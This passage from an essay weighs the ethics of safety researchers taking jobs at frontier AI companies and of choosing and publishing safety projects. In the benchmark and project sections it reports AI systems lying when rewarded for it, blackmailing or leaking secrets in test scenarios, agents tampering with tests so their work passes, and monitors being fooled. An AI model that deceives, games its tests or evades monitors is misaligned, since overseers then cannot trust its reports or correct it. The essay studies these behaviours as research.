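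Williams didn't think refusing to take part was always right. In his second case, Jim arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to shoot twenty innocent captives. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably accept. He complained only that utilitarians find the answer obvious.

A pretraining engineer is in nearly the same position as George if they fear AI but take the job because a more eager engineer would otherwise get it. A safety researcher is more like a chemist whom the laboratory hires to stop the gas from leaking. That chemist helps the laboratory stay open, but spends each day preventing the harm that worries George. If a researcher's deepest commitment is to preventing catastrophe, integrity could be a reason to accept the job.

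MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, makes a similar argument about people who take morally controversial jobs to give away their salaries. His example is Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks this took more integrity than refusing would have. He argues that someone who dislikes an industry because it does harm should revise that dislike if working there would reduce the harm. This is sound as far as it goes, but anyone who wants the job has a motive to accept it. MacAskill recognises that colleagues can gradually change a person's values, and suggests declaring your intentions so publicly that abandoning them would be embarrassing.

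### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

Jonathan Glover gave a consequentialist answer to Williams in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It." He accepted that an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference, but he thought people believe far too often that their own acts make none. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) sets out the argument.

His best-known example involves 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. Each villager has a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one plate, each has taken somebody's lunch. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that we should assign each person a share of the total harm, even when nobody could detect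 the effect of what that person did. He called this the principle of divisibility.

To apply the principle to a frontier company, suppose it has 5,000 employees and raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or 16,000 for each employee if they share the blame equally. By the same arithmetic, if a safety team of 50 people reduces the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, each member's share of the credit is 160,000 lives saved in expectation. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why nobody at such a company should take comfort in being one of thousands of employees.

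Divisibility doesn't refute the claim that somebody else would do the same job. Glover thinks taking the job isn't wrong if the replacement would do exactly the same things. He looked instead for effects that people overlook, such as spirals. When a political party loses voters, it becomes less worth voting for, so it loses more. A company's reputation among researchers could work in the same way. Each respected researcher who joins could make the next person more comfortable about joining, and a resignation like Coxon's could encourage others to object.

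Glover wasn't persuaded by the question "what if everyone did it?", because the answer depends on how you describe the act. It would be terrible if every able person went to work at a frontier company, but it might be good if every able person who went there did only safety work and argued for a pause, so a researcher can usually find a description that gives the answer they want.

He also worried that if people came to believe harmful-looking acts are fine whenever they make no difference, they would use bad versions of the argument to excuse terrible behaviour. One response is to share the principle only with a few people who can apply it properly. That is hopeless in an industry where anyone can use the excuse, including the engineers whose skills make the most difference.

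### Different kinds of complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, was giving a medical talk in a war-torn country when a young soldier asked her whether he should use a condom when he raped someone. She said yes. Her advice might protect a victim from disease, but she wondered whether giving it had made her part of the crime. According to Slim's review of *On Complicity and Compromise*, these doubts led her to write the book with the philosopher Robert Goodin in 2013.

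*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), a short summary of the book of the same name, defines complicity as contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. A co-principal takes part in the wrong itself and bears full responsibility for it. The getaway driver in a bank robbery is a co-principal because he shares the gang's plan and carries out part of it. A teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit because she contributes to the robbery, but she isn't to blame. A neighbour who disapproves of the gang but keeps quiet about an earlier robbery may have contributed nothing. But the neighbour's silence does contribute if the gang robs again because it knows he won't talk.

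Contributors also differ in how much they contribute. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists the main questions to ask. Would the wrong have happened without this contribution? How close was it to the wrong in the chain of causes? Could the contributor undo it? Did they help make the plan, and how willingly did they follow it? The authors combine the answers in a formula:

Blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

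Responsibility here depends on whether people acted freely and knew what they were contributing to. The teller at gunpoint did not act freely, and so has no responsibility and no blame. Someone can be to blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, because the first part of the formula doesn't depend on purpose.

Suppose a frontier AI company does wrong by exposing everybody to a risk of extinction without their consent. A pretraining engineer there then looks like a co-principal. The same work treats consultants who install a biometric database for an oppressive regime as co-principals in what the regime does with it. The engineer doesn't want anyone to die but does want to build the model, and building it creates the risk. An engineer who dislikes the plan and follows it only for fear of losing the job would be a contributor instead, but that fear is a weak defence when several rival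 companies would like to hire the engineer.

A safety evaluator tests models for dangerous abilities before release, very near the end of the chain of contributions. If the company can't release a model without the evaluator's approval, that approval is essential to any harm that follows. But the evaluator can also prevent the harm by withholding approval, provided managers accept a bad result. If they release the model anyway, the test may mainly reassure the public. An evaluator who wants to know how complicit the job is should therefore find out what managers did the last time a model failed a test.

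Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside neural networks, and their work is usually further from a model's release than an evaluator's is. They resemble a scientist who improves a facial recognition algorithm that others later misuse, and who therefore contributes to the misuse without taking part in it. If nobody uses a finding to build stronger models, the researcher may not have contributed to the wrong at all. But colleagues who have learned a technique can't unlearn it, so this contribution is harder to undo than that of an evaluator, who can withdraw approval before the release.

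Lepora and Goodin write that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation". Oskar Schindler, for example, ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. In their view, a complicit person has to justify their part in the wrong, and may be able to. They object to people who deny having any part in it because their own intentions are pure. By this standard, "I only work on safety" is an incomplete defence, because the researcher still has to show that the good they do outweighs their contribution to the wrong.

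### How much good would be enough

80,000 Hours advises against taking a job that directly causes serious harm for the sake of a greater good, but it allows exceptions. Benefits about 100 times as large as the harms probably outweigh most moral objections, though people with different moral views might set the figure anywhere from 10 to 1,000. If the harm is a side effect rather than the means of doing good, a much smaller ratio, perhaps two to five, may be enough. It also matters whether the people harmed have consented and whether anyone is exploiting them.

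In the invented example of the safety post, the good done is six times the harm if the company had an even chance of filling the post anyway, and 14 times if the chance was 90%. With short timelines, these ratios fall to two and about five. All four are far below 100. It counts in the researcher's favour that speeding up AI is a side effect of safety work, but nobody asked the public for consent, which counts against the researcher.

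MacAskill offers a way around the problem of consent. He imagines an engineer at an oil company who emits less carbon than her replacement would have. Carbon dioxide harms everyone a little, so reducing the total leaves nobody worse off, and a well-informed victim would want her to take the job. Extinction would likewise kill everybody, so if a safety researcher lowers the overall chance of it, nearly everyone alive has a reason to want that researcher to join the company. The comparison with Schindler is less reassuring, because he deliberately ran his factories badly, whereas a good safety researcher usually helps the company run better.

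This defence fails if the researcher is wrong about the benefits, and 80,000 Hours thinks people usually are. Unusually high estimates tend to be too high, even before pay and prestige distort them. A researcher who thinks the good only just outweighs the harm should probably decline the work.

### Carlsmith's reasoning

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, makes an unusually blunt moral case against his own job. He gives a double-digit probability that powerful AI will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

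He then asks what could justify building superintelligence anyway. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits are enough while developers know so little about how to make it safe. He thinks even a selfish person would probably do better if developers waited at least a few years. The only justification he finds viable is that somebody else would build it otherwise. He warns that people can abuse this too, for instance when their real motive is to be involved. He would prefer the world to use agreements and enforcement to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers understand it far better. He thinks a wiser world would not allow any company to try it now.

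But he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down unilaterally, much less that people who care about safety should refuse to work there. He says two Anthropic safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, seem to him to be acting rightly. He says the same of people he knows at institutions he thinks are more likely to be harmful.

In a footnote, Carlsmith accepts that a job could do good and still break a moral rule, and he says he won't try to settle the question there. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that at least some of the people he knows in these jobs are doing right. A follower of Williams would want more argument than that. Intuitions about particular people are a normal part of moral reasoning, but they are less reliable when the people are your friends and the same judgment applies to your own next job.

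In another footnote, Carlsmith answers a more technical objection. Some decision theorists think you should choose as if you were setting a policy for everyone who reasons as you do, because their choices will tend to match yours. On this view, if all the companies would be safer stopping together, Anthropic should stop. Carlsmith replies that some competitors seem determined to charge ahead whatever anyone else does. Their decisions don't depend on the kind of reasoning Anthropic would be using, so they wouldn't match Anthropic's restraint.

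This is a reasonable answer for a company considering whether to stop alone, though it was probably more convincing when Carlsmith wrote it in late 2025, before Altman and Musk had said they were open to slowing down. It is less convincing for an individual employee. A safety researcher's decision most resembles those of other safety researchers, who read the same essays and get offers from the same companies. Hardly any of them are determined to race regardless, so each should ask what would happen if they all accepted. Carlsmith already worries that too many safety researchers have gone to Anthropic.

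One reader commented that the essay reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and was amazed that it reached the opposite conclusion. The reader mainly complained that Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative to joining the company, working openly against it. He could have campaigned as a lobbyist, diplomat or public writer for an international treaty to restrain Anthropic and all its rivals.

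The complaint is partly unfair, because Carlsmith does discuss working for restraint from outside. He answers that a pause mostly gives safety researchers more time, so somebody still has to do the research, and that a company can also promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. Another reader thought he and the critic disagreed only about how strong the objections were. But Carlsmith chose not to explain how he had compared the job with his other options, so readers can't check the comparison that matters most. Someone who believes a company has no right to do what it is doing would normally think first about opposing it, so if they join instead, they need a specific reason why their work inside will achieve more.

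### Rotblat and the condition that failed

If the only good reason to build something terrible is that a worse actor would build it first, that reason lasts only as long as the worse actor is a threat. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, took this seriously. He arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944 to work on the atomic bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said his only reason was fear of a German bomb. He hoped that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using one.

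At Los Alamos, Rotblat saw how much money and labour the Americans needed to build the bomb, and he began to doubt that Germany could do the same during the war. In March 1944, a remark by General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave him what *Rotblat Account* calls "a disagreeable shock". Rotblat came to believe that the Americans also had the Soviet Union in mind as a target. Conversations with the physicist Niels Bohr made him think harder about what scientists were responsible for.

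Rotblat stayed anyway, very unhappily, for most of the year. He explained, in a passage quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, that he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their project long before, and he resigned. According to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash movement against nuclear weapons, the authorities had a thick dossier accusing him of spying. His belongings disappeared on the train journey home, and he wasn't allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, writes that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

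Rotblat's excuse depended on what one country, Germany, was doing, and he left when he learned that it had stopped work on a bomb. But a small chance of a German shortcut had kept him there for months after he began to have doubts. The race argument about AI depends on a much vaguer condition, because some less careful company or government might always be about to make a breakthrough. Anyone who waits to be certain that none is will never leave. Rotblat also took a long time to find out that the Germans had stopped, and an AI employee who hears about rivals mainly from managers could be just as badly informed.

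An essay in Philosophy Now points out that the atomic bomb has long outlasted the concerns of the people who invented it. The essay is reluctant to judge weapons researchers of the 1930s and early 1940s harshly, because it wasn't yet clear how far others could turn their work to new purposes. The bomb made that clear to everyone, so AI researchers have less excuse than the physicists did for being surprised if the same happens to their work.

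In AI, the excuse would most clearly fail if the companies agreed to stop and each could verify that the others were complying. It would also fail if the employee's own company proved no more careful than its rivals, or if nobody knew how to control the system.

A company can also lose the excuse of necessity by its own conduct. If it says it can't slow down alone but lobbies against rules that would slow everyone down, its staff should stop believing that claim, because a company that races only out of necessity should want such rules. Wiblin says Anthropic was quietly circulating a weak federal bill, which is evidence of such lobbying, though one draft bill isn't conclusive.

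Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that the company would do so. A reader asked him what conditions would make dropping out right, and the same question applies to every employee who relies on the race argument. It is best to write down an answer before joining, including what evidence would count and when to check for it.

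If the excuse fails, employees are affected differently. A pretraining engineer who believes the risk is serious has almost no other defence. A safety evaluator can still say that the company will build the model anyway and that testing makes it less dangerous. That defence can hold even if the company is wrong, but only if the tests change what the company does.

### The colleague who knows and the colleague who doubts

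Suppose two pretraining engineers write equally good code for the same model. One thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone, and the other thinks the danger is mostly science fiction. The first is more to blame under Lepora and Goodin's formula, because it multiplies all the other factors by responsibility, which depends on knowledge.

If only knowledge counted, though, people could avoid blame by choosing not to find out. In their 2013 book, Lepora and Goodin close this gap by treating culpable ignorance like knowledge, so a person is complicit if they should have known that they were contributing to a wrong. Anyone at a frontier company would struggle to claim that they had never heard the warnings, since some of the most senior researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have given them publicly. An engineer who has studied the evidence and honestly found it weak is less to blame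 than one who owns shares in the company and has never looked at it.

Doubt about the danger also has to be very strong before it makes much difference to whether the work is permissible. An engineer who puts the risk at 1% disagrees sharply with one who puts it at 20%, but few people would board an aeroplane with a 1% chance of crashing. The doubter would need good grounds for a figure far below 1% before the danger stopped being a serious objection to the work.

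Among engineers doing the same job, one who knows the danger is more culpable than one who honestly doubts it, and only slightly more culpable than one who has avoided the question. But knowing the danger can also lead people to different work. Hubinger believes the danger is grave and spends his time trying to reduce it, so he has a much better defense of his work than a frightened pretraining engineer does. The honest doubter may be the least to blame, but is also the least likely to notice if the race argument stops being true, because they never needed it to justify their work.

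## Choosing projects and deciding what to publish

Safety researchers still have to choose what to work on, wherever they are employed. Two members of the same safety team may both call their work alignment, even though one studies how a model could deceive its testers and the other spends a year making that model more agreeable to customers.

### How safety work speeds AI up

Safety research has its most direct side effect on capabilities when it produces a method that makes models more useful. For example, a method that stops a chatbot from confidently stating falsehoods also makes the chatbot easier to sell.

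A finding about how networks work can also help researchers design better ones, though people in the field disagree about how often this has happened. Some can't name a leading model that owes its accuracy to interpretability, while others point to a 2022 network design that drew on it.

Tests designed for safety research can also end up serving other purposes. GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its creators hoped it would help researchers learn to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but developers came to use it to measure how much science models know. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used GPQA as half of the measure of general knowledge that it compared with safety scores.

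### The dispute over human feedback

Safety researchers have argued most about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people pick the better of a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those choices. They then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This means developers don't have to write a formula for a good answer, which had long seemed one of the hardest parts of making AI do what people want.

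Paul Christiano first wrote about RLHF in 2015 and began working on it at OpenAI in 2017, according to his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He considered starting with computer-generated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people from the outset. The first project went surprisingly well. An early attempt with language models didn't, but by 2019 a team under Geoffrey Irving had built much of the necessary software and got RLHF working on them. Christiano later took over the team and refined the method until it looked ready for products. He left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and former colleagues used RLHF in OpenAI's products.

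OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, the fastest growth they could recall for a consumer internet application. Christiano had meant human feedback as a first step towards supervising dangerous AI, and it was now part of a product that had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He published his defence in January 2023.

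Christiano argued that researchers can't get far with the hard problems of alignment until someone has put the simple solutions into practice. It is hard to convince anyone that human feedback will fail in some subtle way if nobody has tried it. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also need the same machinery. As for the risk of speeding up AI, he thought human feedback still mattered little to revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted human feedback before long anyway. He later guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by "a few days".

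He also disliked the idea of delaying AI by leaving it badly behaved. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters turn against them. The delay might also be temporary, because if people underestimate AI for longer, money may pour in later and make the change more abrupt.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where many safety researchers publish, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that ChatGPT had caught on because it was free and easy to talk to. They turned out to be closer than either had thought once Habryka explained that he was comparing his $10 billion with a total of $200–500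 billion invested in AI that year. Christiano estimated that a 2–5% increase in investment might bring powerful AI forward by a week or two, and that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT was probably one to four weeks. Habryka expected this money to do three to five times as much harm as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly to building general AI. He also saw some chance that it had made the race much worse.

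Neither Christiano nor Habryka had good evidence on how much human feedback contributed. OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-3 a few months apart, the first trained to imitate highly rated answers and the later one trained with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the later version was only modestly better, but OpenAI may have changed other things between them. Microsoft then released a chatbot for its search engine Bing that was aggressive towards users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took this as a sign that RLHF made the difference in whether people would pay for a product.

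Christiano also thought someone else would have done the work. He said John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would obviously have found this method or something as good. Another commenter replied that in that case Christiano's work had achieved nothing. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters. That is true, but it applies to the harm as well as the good. In the job-choice formula, a high chance of replacement reduces both the safety gained and the acceleration caused, so a researcher can't use that chance to discount only the acceleration.

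Critics can now also point out that the human-feedback teams built some of the early tools for applying reinforcement learning to language models, which "reasoning" models later relied on. Nobody has measured how much this helped. The benefits are also still uncertain. Christiano accepts that most of the good he claims for the work isn't real if training on human judgements can't be extended to much stronger AI.

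### Secrecy and its costs

To limit side effects, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private unless somebody made a specific case for releasing them.

In *2018 update our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) explained the policy by comparing two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic uses upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. It makes calculations more trustworthy but never faster, so someone who discovered its equivalent in AI could safely tell everyone. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to inventing the programs that can. Soares thought it was very hard to know in advance which of the two a MIRI discovery would resemble.

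Soares also had a psychological reason for keeping research private by default. MIRI's researchers found themselves flinching from ideas that might be dangerous to share, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms. Under the policy, they could have an idea first and worry afterwards about whether it was dangerous to share. He expected the policy to make it harder to hire people, raise money and get useful criticism, but he thought the research would still go faster overall.

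MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the new research, and a shorter notice, *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy*, quotes Soares as saying that it had "largely failed". Most ambitious research fails, so this alone is weak evidence against secrecy.

Thomas Kwa joined MIRI in September 2022 and described the following year in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Soares wouldn't tell Kwa's team most of his ideas because he thought they were too close to capabilities research, and the team needed his approval to pass on the ideas he did share. The team's whole purpose was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so its members couldn't easily tell which of their ideas came from his. This gave them a strong incentive to share nothing. When they finally discussed the work with an outside researcher, he found enough problems that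 Kwa would have left earlier if Kwa had heard about them sooner.

Besides secrecy, Kwa blamed the team's inexperience and its difficulty communicating with Soares. He suggested working in public until the results start to look impressive and then going private. That approach would have suited his project, which never reached that stage. It is riskier for a project that succeeds, because competitors may already have learned from its early papers where to look.

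The polemical essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment* takes the complaint further, arguing that nobody can work out how to build a safe general intelligence without learning something about how to build one, so the most promising safety work will usually be of some use in making AI more capable. A researcher who avoids all such work will avoid the safety work most likely to succeed. The essay also argues that people who build powerful systems can't apply safety research that is kept from them.

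One reader of the essay thought it unfair to researchers who decide case by case, and described a situation in which withholding an idea does little harm. Suppose you have an idea that, if it is right, every developer will have to discover on the way to general AI. You can keep it to yourself, work on its implications for safety, and publish that work once somebody else has published the idea. But if powerful AI is only three years away, others may have little time to use the safety work after it appears.

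### Trading safety against speed

Some researchers judge a project by the ratio of its safety benefit to its capability side effect. This favours a project with a tiny benefit and no side effect over almost anything else. Others would subtract one from the other:

Value of a project = safety progress − X × acceleration

Suppose that one unit of safety progress takes about as much labour as one unit of acceleration, and that one unit of acceleration does as much harm as X units of safety do good. A project that produces ten units of safety and one of acceleration is then worth 10 − X, while a project that produces one unit of safety and no acceleration is worth 1. The first project is better as long as X is below 9. X corresponds to k in the earlier calculation for choosing a job.

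Other people refuse to do anything on the critical path to stronger models, which amounts to setting X extremely high or distrusting anybody's estimate of it. This refusal usually has exceptions. In a request quoted in *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, Soares asks people to stop pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, but exempts advances that are a regretted side effect of alignment research. A stricter version would rule those out too. A milder one accepts side effects but objects to building a bigger model to study its dangers sooner, because researchers can study them when the model arrives anyway. Frontier companies have justified building stronger models as a way to study the dangers sooner.

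Researchers who are excited about a project will tend to guess that X is low, and a flat refusal gives them less room to fool themselves than a formula does. But the refusal is only useful if people can recognise the critical path. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so few of them would have placed human feedback on that path.

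### What evidence would fix the rate

By a rough estimate, the average safety project speeds up AI progress only slightly. If a tenth of AI researchers work on safety and none of them worry about side effects, one estimate is that they speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Secrecy looks more harmful. Suppose there are ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, all equally able. If every safety researcher moved to capabilities research, its workforce would grow by at most a tenth. If they instead stopped publishing and this halved the speed of their work, the world would lose half of its safety research. But a few projects may have much larger side effects than the average, and critics think the work on human feedback was one of them.

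X also depends on what people would do with the time they lose, which is why Karnofsky thinks a delay is worth more now than it was ten years ago. Christiano likewise thought that speeding up AI by a week in 2018 did little harm. He is right if the speed-up moved the whole schedule forward, because the world then lost a week in 2018, when little was happening. But if it shortened the last stretch before powerful AI, the world will lose a week when thousands of people are working on safety and governments may be negotiating.

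Companies could measure part of this by training two copies of the same model, one with a new safety method and one without, and comparing their dangerous behaviour and how well they do paid work. They could also record which capabilities teams adopt the method and how long rivals take to find it independently. Outsiders rarely see such data. Even perfect data wouldn't settle the value of the safety gain, because people disagree about whether today's methods will work at all on much stronger systems.

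### The safetywashing study and what followed

Safetywashing means presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety, or using safety work to make a product look safer than it is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked which safety benchmarks, or standard tests, would let a company do this.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ordinary abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine each model's results into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with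 one another, so a safety test whose correlation with capability is higher than this is hard to distinguish from another capability test.

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resists tricks written by people to defeat its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
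| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could improve its scores on these just by training a bigger model, and then advertise the result as safety. Ren and colleagues put some of the blame on the research community, where researchers describe capabilities work as safety work to win grants, and papers by well-known safety teams tend to be labeled safety work automatically. They recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

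These correlations can't give us a value for X. They show that some safety scores rise as models get stronger, but not that working on the problems those scores measure makes models stronger. They are more useful for deciding whether to work on a problem. If bigger models will solve it anyway, a safety researcher should probably work on something else. Still, a low correlation doesn't prove that a test measures anything important.

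Some of the same team then built *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which measures honesty separately from knowledge. Researchers ask a model a factual question neutrally to find out what it believes, then put it in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing a misleading press statement. The model counts as lying if it contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). A company that used accuracy to measure honesty would have wrongly concluded that honesty improved with computing power.

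Results from 2026 are less clear. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60, where 1 is a perfect match) but were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (general knowledge had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding these behaviors). When they expanded the second comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation shrank to −0.16, but the uncertainty was too wide to tell whether the relationship was really weaker. An apparent trade-off between two other safety tests was strong among seven models but disappeared among 18. Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety from one company to another, which suggests that developers' choices matter, though the study couldn't show why the models differed.

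Other tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions, give conflicting results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several tests on which more capable models misbehaved more or were easier to attack. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, found that more capable agents were generally safer. Ren and colleagues were right that each test needs checking, but checking it on only a handful of models is of little use.

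A ranking can also leave out the worst danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 just because it can help design weapons, which GPT-2 could not do.

### When AI systems do the research

Anthropic has a team trying to hand safety research over to AI systems, and some outsiders want a separate organisation that doesn't train frontier models to do the same. They argue that the bottleneck is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and that building it could take more than two years. With good enough software, a model available to outsiders might do safety research as well as a company's newer one. Sceptics reply that this work needs so much computing power and such early access to models that people who want to do it should join an AI company.

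In either case, the side effect is unusually hard to avoid, because software that lets a model run a hundred interpretability experiments overnight will also let it run a hundred experiments on training stronger models.

Suppose powerful AI is 24 months away and the safety field makes one unit of progress a month. A tool that doubles the speed of both safety and capabilities research would bring powerful AI forward to 12 months. The safety field would make two units a month, so it would still finish with 24, and governments would have a year less to prepare. But if safety researchers got the tool three months before anyone else, they would finish with 27 units. These numbers are invented, but they show that tools that speed up both kinds of research help safety only if safety researchers get them first, or get a larger share of the computing power that runs them.

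Capabilities research may also be easier to automate than safety research because success is easier to score. R-Judge, a safety test examined by Wang and colleagues, measures how well a model can judge whether records of an AI agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 out of 1 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models they tested. An automated researcher told to improve that score could find this trick and report success. Better ways of checking safety results may therefore be the most valuable thing to build and publish, since they help capabilities research less than general research software does.

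### Questions to ask of a project

Suppose a researcher at a frontier company wants to stop AI agents from cheating on programming tasks. When told to make software pass a set of tests, some agents tamper with the tests instead of fixing the software. The researcher plans to train a monitor to detect cheating and to penalise agents it catches during training.

The researcher should first ask which serious failure the project addresses, and whether stronger models would still have it. Christiano asks for an argument on these points before anyone describes work on human feedback as alignment. A project on agents that deceive their graders looks promising, because such agents could later deceive their overseers. But some agents may cheat only because they can't do the task, and that cheating will stop as models get stronger. The researcher can compare several generations of models and stop studying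 any form of cheating that is already disappearing.

A researcher choosing a project should also consider who would do the work otherwise. Customers complain about software that doesn't run, so the product team will deal with blatant cheating within months. The team has much less reason to look for cheating that no customer notices, so the researcher should concentrate on that kind.

A small trial can then roughly estimate the side effect. The researcher trains two copies of the same agent, one with the monitor and one without. Suppose the monitor halves hidden cheating and raises the share of paid tasks the agent completes from 50% to 52%. That is a good trade unless X is enormous. If the share rises to 65% and hidden cheating barely changes, the researcher has just improved the product. Agents may also learn to fool the monitor instead of behaving better, so the researcher needs a second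 check that isn't used in training.

The last decision is what to publish. Other safety researchers need examples of hidden cheating and figures on how often it happens. Rival product teams would get more from the details of the training method. If the trial showed only a small side effect, the researcher should publish both, because other companies can't use the method to make their agents safer unless they see it. If the side effect was large, the researcher could publish the examples and share the method privately with other safety teams. Either way, it is sensible to hold some examples back so that developers can't train their models on the whole test. MASK holds back 500 of its 1,500 examples.

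A project can still turn into product work after a good start. One sign is that the team's safety score goes up whenever the company trains a bigger model, even when the team has done nothing. The team may also start planning around launch dates or counting satisfied customers in its reports. A more worrying sign is that managers welcome results that make the model look good and hold back the ones that don't. Researchers who notice these signs should ask what danger would get worse if the project ended. If nobody on the team can name one, they should ask for a different project.

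## Working with capabilities colleagues day to day

Even a well-chosen project helps only once the people who build the company's models use the results. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that his team's main difficulty used to be working out the ideal approach, but is now getting obviously useful things adopted inside a complicated organisation. The team therefore needs people who can put ideas into practice as well as people who can think of them.

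Most of these ideas affect somebody else's work. The engineers who maintain the training software have their own deadlines, and a safety researcher can rarely order them to do anything. The researcher has to rely on political capital, the limited goodwill and credibility an employee can use to get a decision changed.

### Ten worried employees

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considered a hard version of this problem in *Ten people on the inside* (2025), which describes a rushed company where only ten employees are really concerned about a catastrophe from misalignment. Their managers sometimes talk about the dangers of AI but don't take misalignment seriously. The ten have some freedom, because the company lets people work on whatever they think is useful, but very little political capital. They can stay as long as putting up with them is easier than firing them.

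The team can't use expensive safety measures. It also can't slow anyone else down, because a colleague whose work gets harder will have the measure removed. Shlegeris concludes that the team should handle the complicated parts of any safety measure itself.

Suppose a new check takes each of 200 engineers 15 minutes a day. That adds up to 50 hours a day, the work of about six full-time engineers, and gives all 200 a reason to want the check removed. If three members of the safety team can do the checking themselves, the company spends less and nobody else has to think about it.

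Shlegeris thought ten such people would be much better than none. He also thought one more safety researcher would make less difference at Anthropic, where many people would already try to take reasonable precautions. The ten can also get help from outside, where far more worried people work. If the careless company is well ahead of its rivals, safety researchers at those rivals could focus on methods the ten can copy. If it is one of several equals, the ten should focus on their own employer and leave research for the whole field to people at other companies.

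In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) later placed this scenario near the bottom of a range of plans. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of careful work. In Plan C, a company with a lead of two to nine months uses that time for safety work. Plan D is the small team with a little computing power. Short timelines make Plan D more likely, because governments and managers have less time to become worried.

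### How much the ten would get

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power, but readers of his essay disputed this. If the company has 1,000 researchers and divides that power equally, ten people get 1%. The argument for 3% was that some of what the ten want to do, such as monitoring how staff use the company's models, would seem sensible even to managers who don't worry about misalignment. Shah started from 1% and lowered his guess to 0.3%, because a safety team usually needs less computing power than a team that trains large models, and the company presumably values its work less, or it would have put more people on it already.

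Another reader thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of the original amount is only 2.5% of the total by the fourth year.

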